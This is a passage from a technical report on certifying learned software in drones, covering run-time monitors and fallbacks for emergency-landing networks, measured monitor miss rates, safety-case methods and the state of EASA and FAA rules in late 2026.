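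Checking the contract takes as many encounters as a direct test, but they are easier to collect because the other aircraft can pass at a safe distance while the team measures the camera's errors. The team can also reuse the data for a new avoidance manoeuvre if it proves the manoeuvre safe within the same band. However, a drone tilts when it swerves, which changes the camera image, so the errors may be larger than those measured in level flight.

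For emergency landings, the contract also has to require the network to detect everyone, because a limit on position errors, such as a conformal margin, doesn't cover people the network misses. A proof about the steering can't show that the network meets this requirement, so the team still has to count the people it misses in representative landings.

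## Adding a monitor and a fallback

If a landing-site network fails too often to meet its target, engineers can add protection that works during the flight. In a design called run-time assurance, the learned function controls the drone while a separate program, the run-time monitor, checks the function's output or the drone's behaviour. When the monitor detects a problem, the drone switches to a fallback, such as hovering, returning to base or opening a parachute. The network can then fail fairly often, as long as the monitor detects nearly all of its failures and the fallback is safe.

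Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper on the "simplex architecture", in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a more capable one that is harder to trust. An automatic system on F-16 fighters applies the same idea to a human pilot. When a crash into the ground is imminent, an autopilot steers the aircraft away from the terrain and then returns control to the pilot.

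### The structure in ASTM F3269

The main standard for this design is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It divides the system into five parts:

| Part | Task | Example for an emergency landing |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, without conventional assurance | A network picks a landing spot |
| Input manager | Filters out invalid or inconsistent data | Software discards a corrupted image |
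| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects the source of control | Software checks the chosen spot |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output at a time | The drone follows the network or the fallback |
| Recovery function | Keeps the drone in a safe state | The motors stop and a parachute opens |

The last four parts need conventional assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these parts must meet the assurance level the complex function would otherwise have needed. If landing in a bad spot could kill several people, the monitor has to meet the strict requirements that the network cannot.

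A monitor can also add weight. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) proposes running the monitor on isolated hardware, to reach a high assurance level without relying on software alone. The design is for drones above 10 kg, so it would not suit the 7 kg defibrillator drone.

ASTM also requires the designer to work out where the protection applies. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R₁, R₂ and so on are those in which each recovery function can keep the drone safe, then

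coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

The monitor and the fallback both have to work. If the monitor works only in daylight and the parachute works only above 30 metres, the system covers only daylight flight above 30 metres. For any other conditions, the designer has to add another monitor or fallback, or rule out flight.

The switch must also happen while the fallback can still work. ASTM distinguishes the outer limits of safe operation from an inner threshold at which the monitor triggers the fallback. The gap between them has to leave enough time:

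time to detect + time to select + time to switch + time to recover ≤ time until the drone leaves the safe limits

Suppose a drone is descending towards its landing spot at 4 metres per second, and its parachute needs 30 metres of height to open and slow it. If the monitor takes 5 seconds to check an image and switching to the parachute takes another second, the drone descends 24 metres before the parachute is triggered. The camera therefore has to take the last useful image at 54 metres or higher. If someone walks onto the spot when the drone is at 40 metres, even a monitor that makes no mistakes will trigger the parachute too late.

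A wider gap leaves more time but causes more false alarms. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth. It doesn't suggest a figure for the rate.

The design works well when the monitor can check something simple. The German Aerospace Center has studied a cargo drone with a monitor that compares the drone's position with the boundary of the permitted area. If the drone crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. Engineers can specify and test that comparison with conventional methods, even if the software that steers the drone is complicated. Checking that a landing spot contains no road or person is much harder.

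### A monitor for emergency landings

Guerin and colleagues applied an earlier version of SORA to their defibrillator drone and arrived at SAIL V, or SAIL VI without an emergency response plan. They considered the cost of meeting such strict requirements potentially prohibitive. They therefore proposed that SORA give credit for actively selecting a landing spot, under these criteria:

| Level | Integrity | Assurance |
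|---|---|---|
| Low | The spots contain no high-risk areas, and the method works in the city, season, time of day and flight height of the operation | The applicant declares that the method meets the integrity criteria |
| Medium | The selection also allows for wind, single failures, and the drone's delays and behaviour | The applicant tests on public data and on local video that the authority has verified, and monitors every learned function |
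| High | Same as medium | A competent third party validates the claim, and tests cover a wide range of light and weather |

An applicant could collect local video safely by first flying a smaller drone with the same camera. The proposal would fill a gap in SORA, and it requires a monitor at the medium level and above. But it doesn't specify how many test landings are needed or how many dangerous spots the monitor may miss.

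In the researchers' prototype, the software uses a segmentation network called MSDnet to propose a landing spot away from roads and cars. The monitor examines only the part of the image around that spot. If it accepts the spot, the drone flies there and opens its parachute. If it rejects the spot, the software proposes another, or ends the flight if another attempt would be unsafe.

To measure the network's uncertainty, the monitor runs MSDnet ten times on the same piece of image, with a different random half of the units in certain layers switched off each time. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. For each pixel, the monitor calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten scores for "road", and accepts the pixel only if

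μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

The limit is one in eight (0.125), the score that random guessing would give each of the eight classes. A pixel with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 passes with 0.11. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it fails with 0.14. The same rule applies to parked and moving cars.

Guerin and colleagues base the rule on a 99.7% confidence interval, but this interval describes the network's scores, not the probability that the ground is a road. If MSDnet mistakes an unfamiliar road surface for a lawn in all ten runs, the road score stays near zero and the monitor accepts the spot.

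Their first results came from two images, one from the same collection as the training data and the other the sunset picture on which MSDnet failed. In the sunset picture, the monitor flagged much of the road that MSDnet had missed. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected the areas to check by hand, calculated no miss rate, and reported that the monitor also missed many regions containing roads.

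### How often the monitors missed dangerous spots

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, measured miss rates on 70 images of towns, taken from a height of about 50 metres. They also made copies of the images with fog, motion blur, different brightness and two kinds of camera fault. They counted roads, cars and buildings as dangerous, but not people, because the drone would land by parachute.

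To save time, the network first labelled a smaller version of each image, and the software ranked possible landing circles. The simplest monitor ran the same network again at full resolution around each circle. A second version added a rule for pixels that could belong to several classes. The rule accepted a pixel that might be a tree or a person, but rejected one that might be a tree or a road. Another version added dropout to the full-resolution check.

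The researchers gave the final landing spot a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any spot that included something dangerous and at most 0.5 for the rest. Without a monitor, the network already lowered the average score on clear images by 0.502, compared with opening the parachute on the spot. The safety gain in this table is the further reduction due to the monitor:

| Images | Monitor | Dangerous spots missed | Safe spots rejected | Safety gain | Added time |
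|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Full resolution | 18.4% | 10.5% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| Clear | Full resolution and class rule | 10.4% | 18.7% | 0.122 | 2.5 s |
| Clear | Full resolution and dropout | 18.4% | 10.7% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| Fog | Full resolution | 34.3% | 20.0% | 0.099 | 0.5 s |
| Motion blur | Full resolution | 5.9% | 50.5% | 0.026 | 0.6 s |

Dropout, the basis of the 2021 prototype, took about half a minute longer and hardly changed the results. The researchers suspect it had little effect because MSDnet has only two dropout layers. A drone with 45 seconds of power left would have about ten seconds to reach the spot after the check.

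In fog, the network's own advantage over the parachute fell from 0.502 to 0.327, and the share of dangerous spots that the monitor missed almost doubled. This is unsurprising, since the monitor uses the same camera and trained weights as the network.

The class rule missed fewer dangerous spots on clear images but reduced the safety gain, because it also rejected more safe ones. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, developed three measures to account for such effects:

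- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = mission performance without the monitor − mission performance with it

They applied the first two to the full-resolution monitor, using 420 clear and altered images. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how many dangerous spots it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone finally landed (a safety gain of 0.108, with a residual hazard of 0.212). An applicant who reports the first figure would greatly overstate the benefit.

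### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose that the network selects a dangerous spot in 1 of 100 emergencies, and that the monitor misses 1 in 20 of these failures. If the two rates multiply, the pair fails in 1 of 2,000 emergencies. The multiplication is correct only if the second rate refers to the selector's own failures:

P(pair fails) = P(selector fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the selector fails)

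A miss rate measured on other errors may be much too low. If fog causes the selector's failures and also makes the monitor miss half of them, the pair fails in 1 of 200 emergencies, ten times as often as expected. Even on clear images, the full-resolution monitor missed 18.4% of dangerous spots. Paired with a selector that fails 1 time in 100, it would miss a failure about 1 time in 540.

By the zero-failure formula, the monitor must catch 59 out of 59 selector failures to show a miss rate of at most 1 in 20 with 95% confidence. If the selector fails once per 100 landings, the team needs about 5,900 landings to see that many failures. Testing the selector and monitor together for a limit of 1 in 2,000 takes 5,990 landings without a failure, almost the same number.

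The direct count also makes better use of the data. If the monitor catches all 59 of the selector's failures in 5,900 landings, the pair has no failures, which supports an upper limit on its failure rate of about 1 in 1,970 with 95% confidence. Multiplying separate 95% bounds for the selector and the monitor gives a looser limit of about 1 in 1,600, and the confidence could be as low as 90%.

The monitor reduces testing only if the team can provoke representative selector failures instead of waiting for them, for example by staging landings in fog, at sunset or over unusual ground. The team could then test the selector on 299 ordinary landings, with no failures allowed, and the monitor on 59 provoked failures, for a total of 358 cases instead of 5,990. Each provoked failure may take several attempts, however. The selector's failure rate also has to be well below 1 in 100 for it to have a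 good chance of passing the 299-landing test.

The provoked failures have to resemble those in real emergencies. Suppose the team provokes failures with fog and low sun, and the monitor misses 1 in 20 of them, but in real use 10% of the selector's failures happen over pale gravel in clear light, where the monitor never raises an alarm. The monitor then misses 14.5% of all failures, and the pair fails in about 1 of 690 emergencies. More tests in fog or low sun wouldn't reveal this higher miss rate.

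The fallback can fail too. If the parachute fails to open properly in 1 of 20 cases, the rate for the whole system rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,000, because nearly every selector failure depends on the parachute.

### Counting the cost of false alarms

In the suburb example, an unguided landing strikes a person 1 time in 50. Suppose that such a landing is the fallback, and that every selector failure the monitor misses leads to a strike. In 10,000 emergencies, a selector that fails 1 time in 100 would cause 100 strikes by itself. With the monitor, 5 of these remain, and the 95 failures it catches become unguided landings, which cause about 2 strikes. Each false alarm also turns a good landing into an unguided one. The total depends heavily on how often this happens:

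| Good spots rejected | Strikes if the selector fails 1 time in 100 | Strikes if the selector fails 1 time in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 20 |
| 1% | 9 | 3 |
| 10% | 27 | 21 |
| 50% | 106 | 101 |

With 10% false alarms, the monitor greatly improves the weaker selector but makes the better one slightly more dangerous, so improving the network can make a useful monitor harmful. With 50% false alarms, the monitor makes both selectors more dangerous.

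The limit of 1 strike in 500 allows 20 strikes in 10,000 emergencies. The weaker selector meets this limit with 1% false alarms but not with 10%. The hundredfold reduction allows only 2 strikes, and the 95 unguided landings after correct alarms cause about that many. Even with no false alarms, meeting the stricter limit therefore requires a better selector or a safer fallback.

Offering the drone another spot after each rejection reduces the effect of wrong rejections. If the monitor has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each good spot, it rejects three in a row only 1 time in 1,000. But motion blur affects the whole image, so rejections in a blurred image are not independent. In the follow-up tests, the monitor rejected half of all safe spots in blurred images, and its safety gain almost disappeared.

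False alarms also make a drone less useful. On a simulated city street, Guerin and colleagues added a monitor to a car that brakes for pedestrians. The monitor prevented half of the accidents but cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. A delivery drone that landed after every false alarm would complete few deliveries, and each unplanned landing would bring its own risk.

### When the monitor is itself learned

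A learned monitor is appealing when nobody can write a simple check. Khatiri and colleagues tested one in their simulations of PX4-Avoidance to see whether erratic steering gives early warning of danger. Their setup reverses the usual arrangement, because the obstacle avoidance is ordinary software and the monitor is a neural network.

A search program moved, resized and rotated box-shaped obstacles to make the flights difficult, and repeated each flight nine or ten times because the results varied. Three of the researchers examined plots of the flight paths and labelled each flight as safe or unsafe, and as certain or uncertain. "Uncertain" meant the drone moved erratically or inconsistently.

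The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on five-second series of the drone's commanded heading, taken from flights well away from obstacles. When the drone turns back and forth in an unusual way, the reconstruction is poor, and a high average error over four successive series triggers an alarm. They tested it on two sets of labelled flights:

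| Result | More varied set | Less varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights that were also uncertain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights that were also unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 of 25 (52%) | 120 of 138 (87%) |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
| Average time from alarm to within 1 m of an obstacle | 50 s | 42 s |

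The monitor detected uncertain flights well, raising alarms in 84% of them in one set and 93% in the other. It predicted danger less well because 36% and 11% of the unsafe flights in the two sets showed no significant uncertainty. In these flights, the drone steered steadily into danger, so even a perfect detector of erratic steering would miss them. The link between uncertainty and danger may also look stronger than it is, because the same people judged both from the same plots.

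A warning of 42 to 50 seconds would leave enough time for almost any fallback, but these drones often hesitated for a long time in front of fixed obstacles. The York controller has three seconds to stop for a person on the landing area, which is shorter than a single five-second series that this monitor examines.

The flights were also deliberately difficult, so the proportions don't apply to normal operation. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary flights is unsafe, and the monitor catches 87% of these and raises false alarms on 10% of safe flights. In 10,000 flights, it would give about 9 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones. Easier flights would probably cause fewer false alarms, but even a 1% rate would mean about 100.

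Under F3269, a monitor needs the conventional assurance that the network lacks, so using a learned monitor brings back the original problem. Guerin and colleagues' monitors reuse MSDnet, so they also lack whatever it failed to learn. An uncertainty wrapper avoids some of these problems, but only for dangers that can be detected from the conditions it measures.

A different sensor would help, such as a thermal camera, which can detect people in the dark. A stored road map could be an even simpler check, and Guerin and colleagues suggest combining public databases with the network. But their drone starts an emergency landing when it can no longer navigate, so it may not know where it is on the map.

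A learned monitor can still be worth having, but the applicant has to treat it as part of the component under test and measure how often it fails at the same time as what it monitors, as with the two networks that read airport signs.

### When no fallback is safe

Every fallback depends on something that may be unavailable in an emergency. Hovering requires power, returning to base requires power and navigation, and a parachute requires height and a suitable place to come down. If a drone's battery is failing over a busy road, all three may be unusable, and even a perfect monitor could only detect the danger.

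Even if the ground below is clear, the wind may carry the drone elsewhere. Suppose it descends under a parachute at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second. From 120 metres, it takes 24 seconds to land and drifts 192 metres. In most towns, there is a road within that distance. If the drone first descends to 40 metres, the drift shrinks to 64 metres. But if the parachute needs 30 metres to open, only 10 metres are left for detecting a problem and switching to the fallback, which is 2.5 seconds for a drone descending at 4 metres per second.

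A fallback that helps in one emergency may cause harm in another. Stopping to hover is sensible when a person is on the landing area, but it can leave a drone in the path of an approaching aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an "interlock monitor" that checks for conditions in which starting a backup manoeuvre would be unsafe. F3269 allows several recovery functions and requires a rule for choosing between them, such as picking the one with the lowest risk, though even that one may be unsafe.

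Where no fallback works, the designer has to add one that does or the operator has to avoid the place. The defibrillator drone, for example, could follow a route that always keeps a suitable landing area within reach, given the wind and the power left after a failure. If the town has no such route, the monitor provides no protection on part of the flight, and the network's own failure rate has to meet the target there.

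## Building and judging the safety case under current rules

By this stage, an applicant may have a hazard assessment, several hundred test landings, simulation results and a monitor backed by a parachute. A safety case connects these by dividing a claim about the drone into smaller claims and supporting each with evidence, so an assessor can see which conclusions depend on which tests. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building one. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers a learned component inside it.

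### SACE for the whole drone

SACE has eight stages. For the emergency landing over the suburb, with the invented figures from the fault tree, they might produce this:

| Stage | What the applicant might write |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The drone flies in daylight and dry weather over districts with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The drone loses power near a school, or a child runs onto the lawn it is approaching |
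| 3. Safe operating concept | The drone lands away from roads and people, and opens its parachute in time if it finds no such spot |
| 4. Safety requirements | The network guides the drone to within two metres of a person on at most 1 landing in 140; the camera fails in at most 4 emergencies in 1,000 |
| 5. Design | The monitor and the parachute have enough time and height to work |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The drone detects a frozen camera image and stops using it |
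| 7. Operation out of context | If dusk falls during a delayed flight, the drone returns early, and an emergency before it gets home still counts |
| 8. Verification | Test landings and simulations show that the finished drone keeps to the safe operating concept |

The seventh stage makes it harder for an applicant to hide failures by defining the operational design domain too narrowly. An applicant who excludes dusk still has to explain what the drone does when an emergency happens at dusk.

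### AMLAS for the network

The team applies AMLAS after using SACE to assign a safety requirement to the network. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. In each stage, the team writes an argument for why the results support the safety requirement.

In scoping, the team records what the rest of the drone relies on the network to do. The limit of 1 strike in 500 applies to the drone, and the fault tree gives the network its share, 1 dangerous touchdown in 140. The team translates this share into performance and robustness requirements that it can check on images. For example, the network might have to detect everyone within ten metres of the chosen spot before the drone descends below 54 metres, at any tilt up to 20 degrees. An assessor should look closely at this translation, because a network can meet every requirement about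 images and still exceed 1 in 140 if the requirements leave out people under awnings.

Data management aims for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Photographs from the wrong height are less relevant, a collection without pale gravel paths is incomplete, and a pedestrian labelled as a bush makes the data inaccurate. Balance means having enough examples of each important case, even the rare ones. Balance helps a network learn, but rare cases make up a far larger share of a balanced test set than of real emergencies, so the team has to weight the results by how often each case occurs in real use before it quotes a failure rate.

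The team also splits the data into one set for training, one for its own tests during development and one for verification, which the developers never see. Suppose a team develops 20 networks, each of which fails on 1 in 100 landings, and tests each on 299 separately drawn landings. Each network has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the team picks a network that passed and reports its 299 clean landings, the claim of 95% confidence is false. The team has to choose a network before testing it on fresh cases. In the verification stage, people independent of the developers run this test and may add formal proofs.

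Deployment means putting the network on the drone's computer and checking it as part of the whole system. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warns that differences between the training computer and the one on the aircraft can introduce subtle discrepancies. If a team compresses its network after the test landings to fit a small computer, it has to either show that the compressed version behaves the same way or repeat the landings.

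AMLAS doesn't prescribe a failure probability or a confidence level. One team could write "at most 1 in 140, with 95% confidence" into its requirements, and another could write "95% accuracy per image". Both teams could complete all six stages, but only the first would address the York claim.

### Adding up the confidence

The claim about the whole drone depends on several figures, each with its own evidence:

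| Figure | Upper limit | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The drone lands unguided | 1 in 100 emergencies | Tests of the camera, computer and power supply |
| An unguided landing strikes a person | 1 in 50 | Pedestrian counts and simulated descents |
| The network guides the drone to within two metres of a person | 1 in 140 | 418 staged landings without such a touchdown |
| Such a touchdown strikes the person | 1 in 4 | Landings beside mannequins |

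Together they give

0.01 × 0.02 + (1/140) × 0.25 = 0.00199

or about 1 strike in 503 emergencies, just within the limit. But if each figure has 95% confidence, the confidence that all four are correct could be as low as 80%. To be sure of 95% overall, the applicant could raise each figure to 98.75%. The network then needs 612 clean landings instead of 418, and the other three figures need stronger evidence too. A safety case that lists four results "at 95% confidence" and claims 95% for the conclusion is wrong, although each result may be correct.

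The calculation also assumes that the staged landings resemble real emergencies. The confidence level doesn't account for doubt about that assumption, so the applicant has to justify it in writing, with records of where, when and how the team collected the data.

### What was hard for a mine drone

*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) gives a useful account of the practical difficulties. Like the mine drone that Hodge and colleagues describe, this one has to find its own way back if it loses the link to its pilot. It flies in newly blasted tunnels that are unsafe for people, and it can't just land there because its battery could ignite methane or coal dust. The first version records the pilot's commands and then carries them out in reverse. It has no learned component, so machine learning caused none of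 the difficulties that follow.

The team identified four hazards and concentrated on one, flying into a wall or a stationary object. They derived safety requirements from the hazards, such as that nobody may put new objects in the area during a flight and that the drone must detect and steer around obstacles on the way back. They also wrote a formal model of the control software, which precisely describes the software's states and what makes it change from one to another. When a simulated drone failed to reverse its commands, they found the faulty logic in the model and corrected it there.

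Long test campaigns in a working mine would disrupt the work and wear out the drone, and the team's test space lacked the mine's harsh conditions. They therefore relied mainly on simulation, and reported these problems with it:

- The simulator didn't detect collisions with the tunnel walls, although hitting a wall was the main hazard.
- It left out unexpected drafts, the natural drift of the drone's motion sensors and the time its computer takes to respond.
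- Three of the five requirements from the system-level analysis, including obstacle avoidance, were missing from the simulated drone's behaviour.
- Repeated runs gave different results.
- The simulation tools came without quality assurance.

Real flights vary too, and a failure probability describes that variation, so different results are not a flaw in themselves. But the researchers didn't know what caused the variation in their simulation. It may have come from the software that links the parts of the simulation or from errors that built up in the physics calculations, in which case it doesn't reflect how real drones vary.

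Ryan and colleagues aimed to show that the risk was tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the standard in British workplace safety. Their paper doesn't give a failure rate. They conclude that simulation helped with the early design but may provide only limited assurance for a mature one. An assessor can therefore check, for every hazard in the safety case, whether the simulator could have shown it happening.

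### Whether current rules require a number

Five sets of rules or guidance are relevant to learned software on drones. None appears to require a fixed failure probability with a stated statistical confidence:

| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | Failure probability with a confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March; no final rules | Mostly process evidence; the guidance behind them includes performance figures and bounds |
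| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August | Not binding, so it can't require one |
| ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard | Draft; publication planned for 31 December | Mostly process evidence; the applicant sets performance thresholds |
| The FAA's AI safety roadmap | In use since 2024 | Not in the roadmap; the FAA expects statistical evidence in individual projects |
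| The FAA's Part 108 drone rule | Final version due by 7 December | Depends on industry standards |

### EASA's proposals

EASA's framework relies on "learning assurance", which extends ordinary development assurance to the training data and the trained model. The definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote closely resembles the York claim, referring to "a specified level of performance" and "an adequate level of confidence". But "adequate" is a judgement rather than a percentage, and the applicant proposes the level of performance.

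Besides process requirements, EASA's 2024 concept paper requires applicants to choose performance measures, check the trained model on independent data and provide quantifiable bounds on how well it generalises. An applicant could meet the last objective by counting test landings without a failure. The objective doesn't set how tight the bound must be, so a bound of 1 failure in 9 could meet it as well as one of 1 in 500. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance.

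The proposed rules build on that paper, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task. EASA published the proposal in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026, AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses to comments on the proposal. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until then, an applicant with a small drone can use the framework as a guide but can't comply with it as a drone rule.

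EASA's proposal may not cover an emergency landing network. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). A network that picks a landing spot after the radio link has failed acts without a pilot, so it seems to fit Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation. Level 2 is more plausible if a pilot can watch the choice and overrule it.

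Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, adds Level 3, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error). EASA (2026) says that Level 3 includes operations where the human user is remote or absent, which describes many drone flights. Issue 03 is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan, and EASA still listed it as a proposal in September.

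That month, EASA (2026) also gave aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific a list of questions for early talks with applicants. The questions are sensible and cover the intended function, the data, the human role, monitoring in service and whether the tests include abnormal conditions, but none explicitly concerns a failure rate or a statistical confidence level. An authority that asked only these questions would learn a lot about how a team built its landing network, but might not find out whether the network fails on 1 demand in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

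### The joint industry standard

EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint AI committee since 2019. Its main project, ED-324/ARP6983, would do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The draft covers only models trained in advance on labelled examples and fixed in flight, and only functions up to Level C. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

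The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

Under the draft, a deployed model counts as software and is either correct or incorrect, while the hardware that runs it can fail at random. The camera and the computer would therefore have failure rates in the fault tree, but the network would not. However, the committee also calls its approach performance-based, with thresholds and accepted levels of error. An applicant could therefore set the threshold at 1 dangerous touchdown in 140 and treat the network as correct if tests confirm that it meets this threshold. The applicant would have to supply both the threshold and the confidence level.

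### The FAA's roadmap and Part 108

The FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how people develop a model, and would rather evaluate the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has named properties for which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that these include "expected error", a statistical measure of errors in use, and "level of confidence", a quantitative assessment of how good the output is. These two properties are closer to the York claim than anything in the European proposals.

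Two networks with similar expected error can differ greatly in how likely they are to fail dangerously. Suppose that one network reports people's positions with an error of 1 metre every time, while another has an error of 0.5 metres on 99% of landings and 50 metres on the rest. Their average errors are almost the same, but only the second is likely to send a drone into a crowd because it misjudged where the crowd was. "Level of confidence" might also mean the network's confidence in a single answer, which can be high when the answer is wrong. An applicant should therefore agree with the FAA on a limit for dangerous errors and on the confidence required that the network stays within it.

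The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed certification rules. The principles include starting with less critical functions, approving only models that no longer learn in use, and gaining experience on lower-risk aircraft, including drones. The FAA decides what evidence it needs project by project, so an applicant could make a strong statistical case under the roadmap, but later applicants can't count on the same terms.

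Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed it in August 2025 and reopened the comment period in early 2026 on right of way and devices that make crewed aircraft electronically visible. On 3 December 2026, AVweb reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was due by 7 December.

The proposal requires drones to detect and avoid other aircraft but leaves much of the technical detail to industry and future standards. A numerical limit could therefore come from a standard such as F3442, whose 2020 edition limited the risk ratio. The applicant would still have to state how much confidence the simulated encounters support.

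Right of way is the most disputed part of the proposed rule and was the subject of more than half of the original comments, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would have right of way over crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position, is taking off or landing, or is in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. But pilots can't yield to a small drone they can't see. The aircraft that would have to yield don't broadcast their position, so the drone can't find them by radio, and safety would depend heavily on its cameras or other sensors.

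AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* summarises a February 2026 report in which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) raised a related concern. Most approved operations rely heavily on broadcast positions, and finding aircraft that don't broadcast depends on technology still in development. The GAO found that the FAA's plans lacked detailed steps for achieving this, and recommended technical milestones and clear roles. The milestones would help an assessor most if they included a measured detection rate for aircraft that don't broadcast.

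### Learned systems close to approval

No camera-based traffic detector that relies on machine learning appears to have received full approval by early December 2026. The systems closest to approval come from Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on neural networks. They use cameras to detect other aircraft and warn the pilot. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that approval was expected in early 2025. AIN (2025) reported in May that Daedalean had applied to EASA to install its Ailumina Vista system on helicopters. That October, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that PilotEye, a related system for aeroplanes, was still going through certification with EASA and the FAA.

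Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told the journalist Alex Scerri in an interview that the company trains the network on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one and then locks it so it doesn't learn in flight. This is the right procedure for obtaining a failure probability, but an outsider would also need to know how many independent encounters the second dataset contains and how many aircraft the network missed.

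Approval would be an important precedent, but it wouldn't settle the question for drones. Avionics News (2023) describes Daedalean's system as Level 1 AI and says the company considers assurance Level C appropriate. At that level, a failure may reduce safety margins and add to the pilot's workload. If the system misses an aircraft, the pilot may still see it, but a drone has no pilot on board to do so. The single-camera version also weighed 13 pounds (5.9 kg), nearly as much as the 7 kg defibrillator drone.

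Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the three engineers, has got further with the paperwork for a second system, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins have agreed in writing on how to show that it complies with the rules. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The company chose the function because little can go wrong. It is at Level D, the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and a poor recommendation wastes fuel. The agreement shows that the FAA can handle a neural network within its existing process, but the stakes are lower than in choosing a landing spot, where a mistake can kill someone.

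### Is process evidence enough?

Regulators have long accepted airliner software on process evidence, and supporters of such evidence can point to airliners' very good safety record. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance aims to give the same confidence in learned components as conventional methods give in ordinary software.

Process evidence can also reveal problems that a count of landings can't. If the team trained a network on photographs of the same streets where it later tested the network, 418 clean landings mean little. An assessor can rule this out only by checking the records of how the team handled its data.

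The opposing view is that the good record belongs to hand-written software, which reviewers could read. Nobody has shown that a team that meets every learning assurance objective will produce a network that fails less often than, say, 1 time in 500. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for judging a process by its earlier products gives the first product of a new process only an even chance of meeting its target. The chance reaches 95% for the next product only after 18 successes in a row, and someone has to observe each earlier product long enough to know that it succeeded.

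An even chance is probably too pessimistic for a careful team, because we know more than the formula assumes. But no one has the service data to say how much more. Backup systems, pilots who can take over and thorough accident investigations also contribute to the safety record of airliners, so it is hard to tell how much of that record is due to software standards.

Testing can show that a landing network meets a limit of 1 in 500, so an authority can require both the count and the records that make it credible, without choosing between the two views. The disagreement matters for limits too strict to confirm by testing. If an authority approves a network on process evidence in those cases, it is making a judgement about an unknown failure rate, and the safety case should present the approval as a judgement.

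### Questions for an assessor

A weak safety case can pass a check that every document exists. It is less likely to survive these questions:

- What is the highest failure probability that the test results allow, and at what confidence? "99% accurate" and "high assurance" are not answers.
- How many independent emergencies did the tests include, and what happened when the network found no landing spot?
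- Who chose the test locations, and had the developers seen images of them?
- How many networks did the team try before one passed?
- Which of the listed hazards could the simulator not have shown?
- Is the software on the drone identical to the software that passed, including any compression?
- What does the drone do if an emergency happens outside the stated conditions?
- What test result would have made the applicant withdraw the claim?

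## Checking the claim in service and after software changes

When an authority approves a landing-site network, it accepts a prediction about future emergencies. Once the drones are in service, the operator can compare that prediction with real emergencies, in places and weather that no test team chose. The comparison is valid only if the operator counts the right events and the software stays the same during the count.

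### What delivery totals can show

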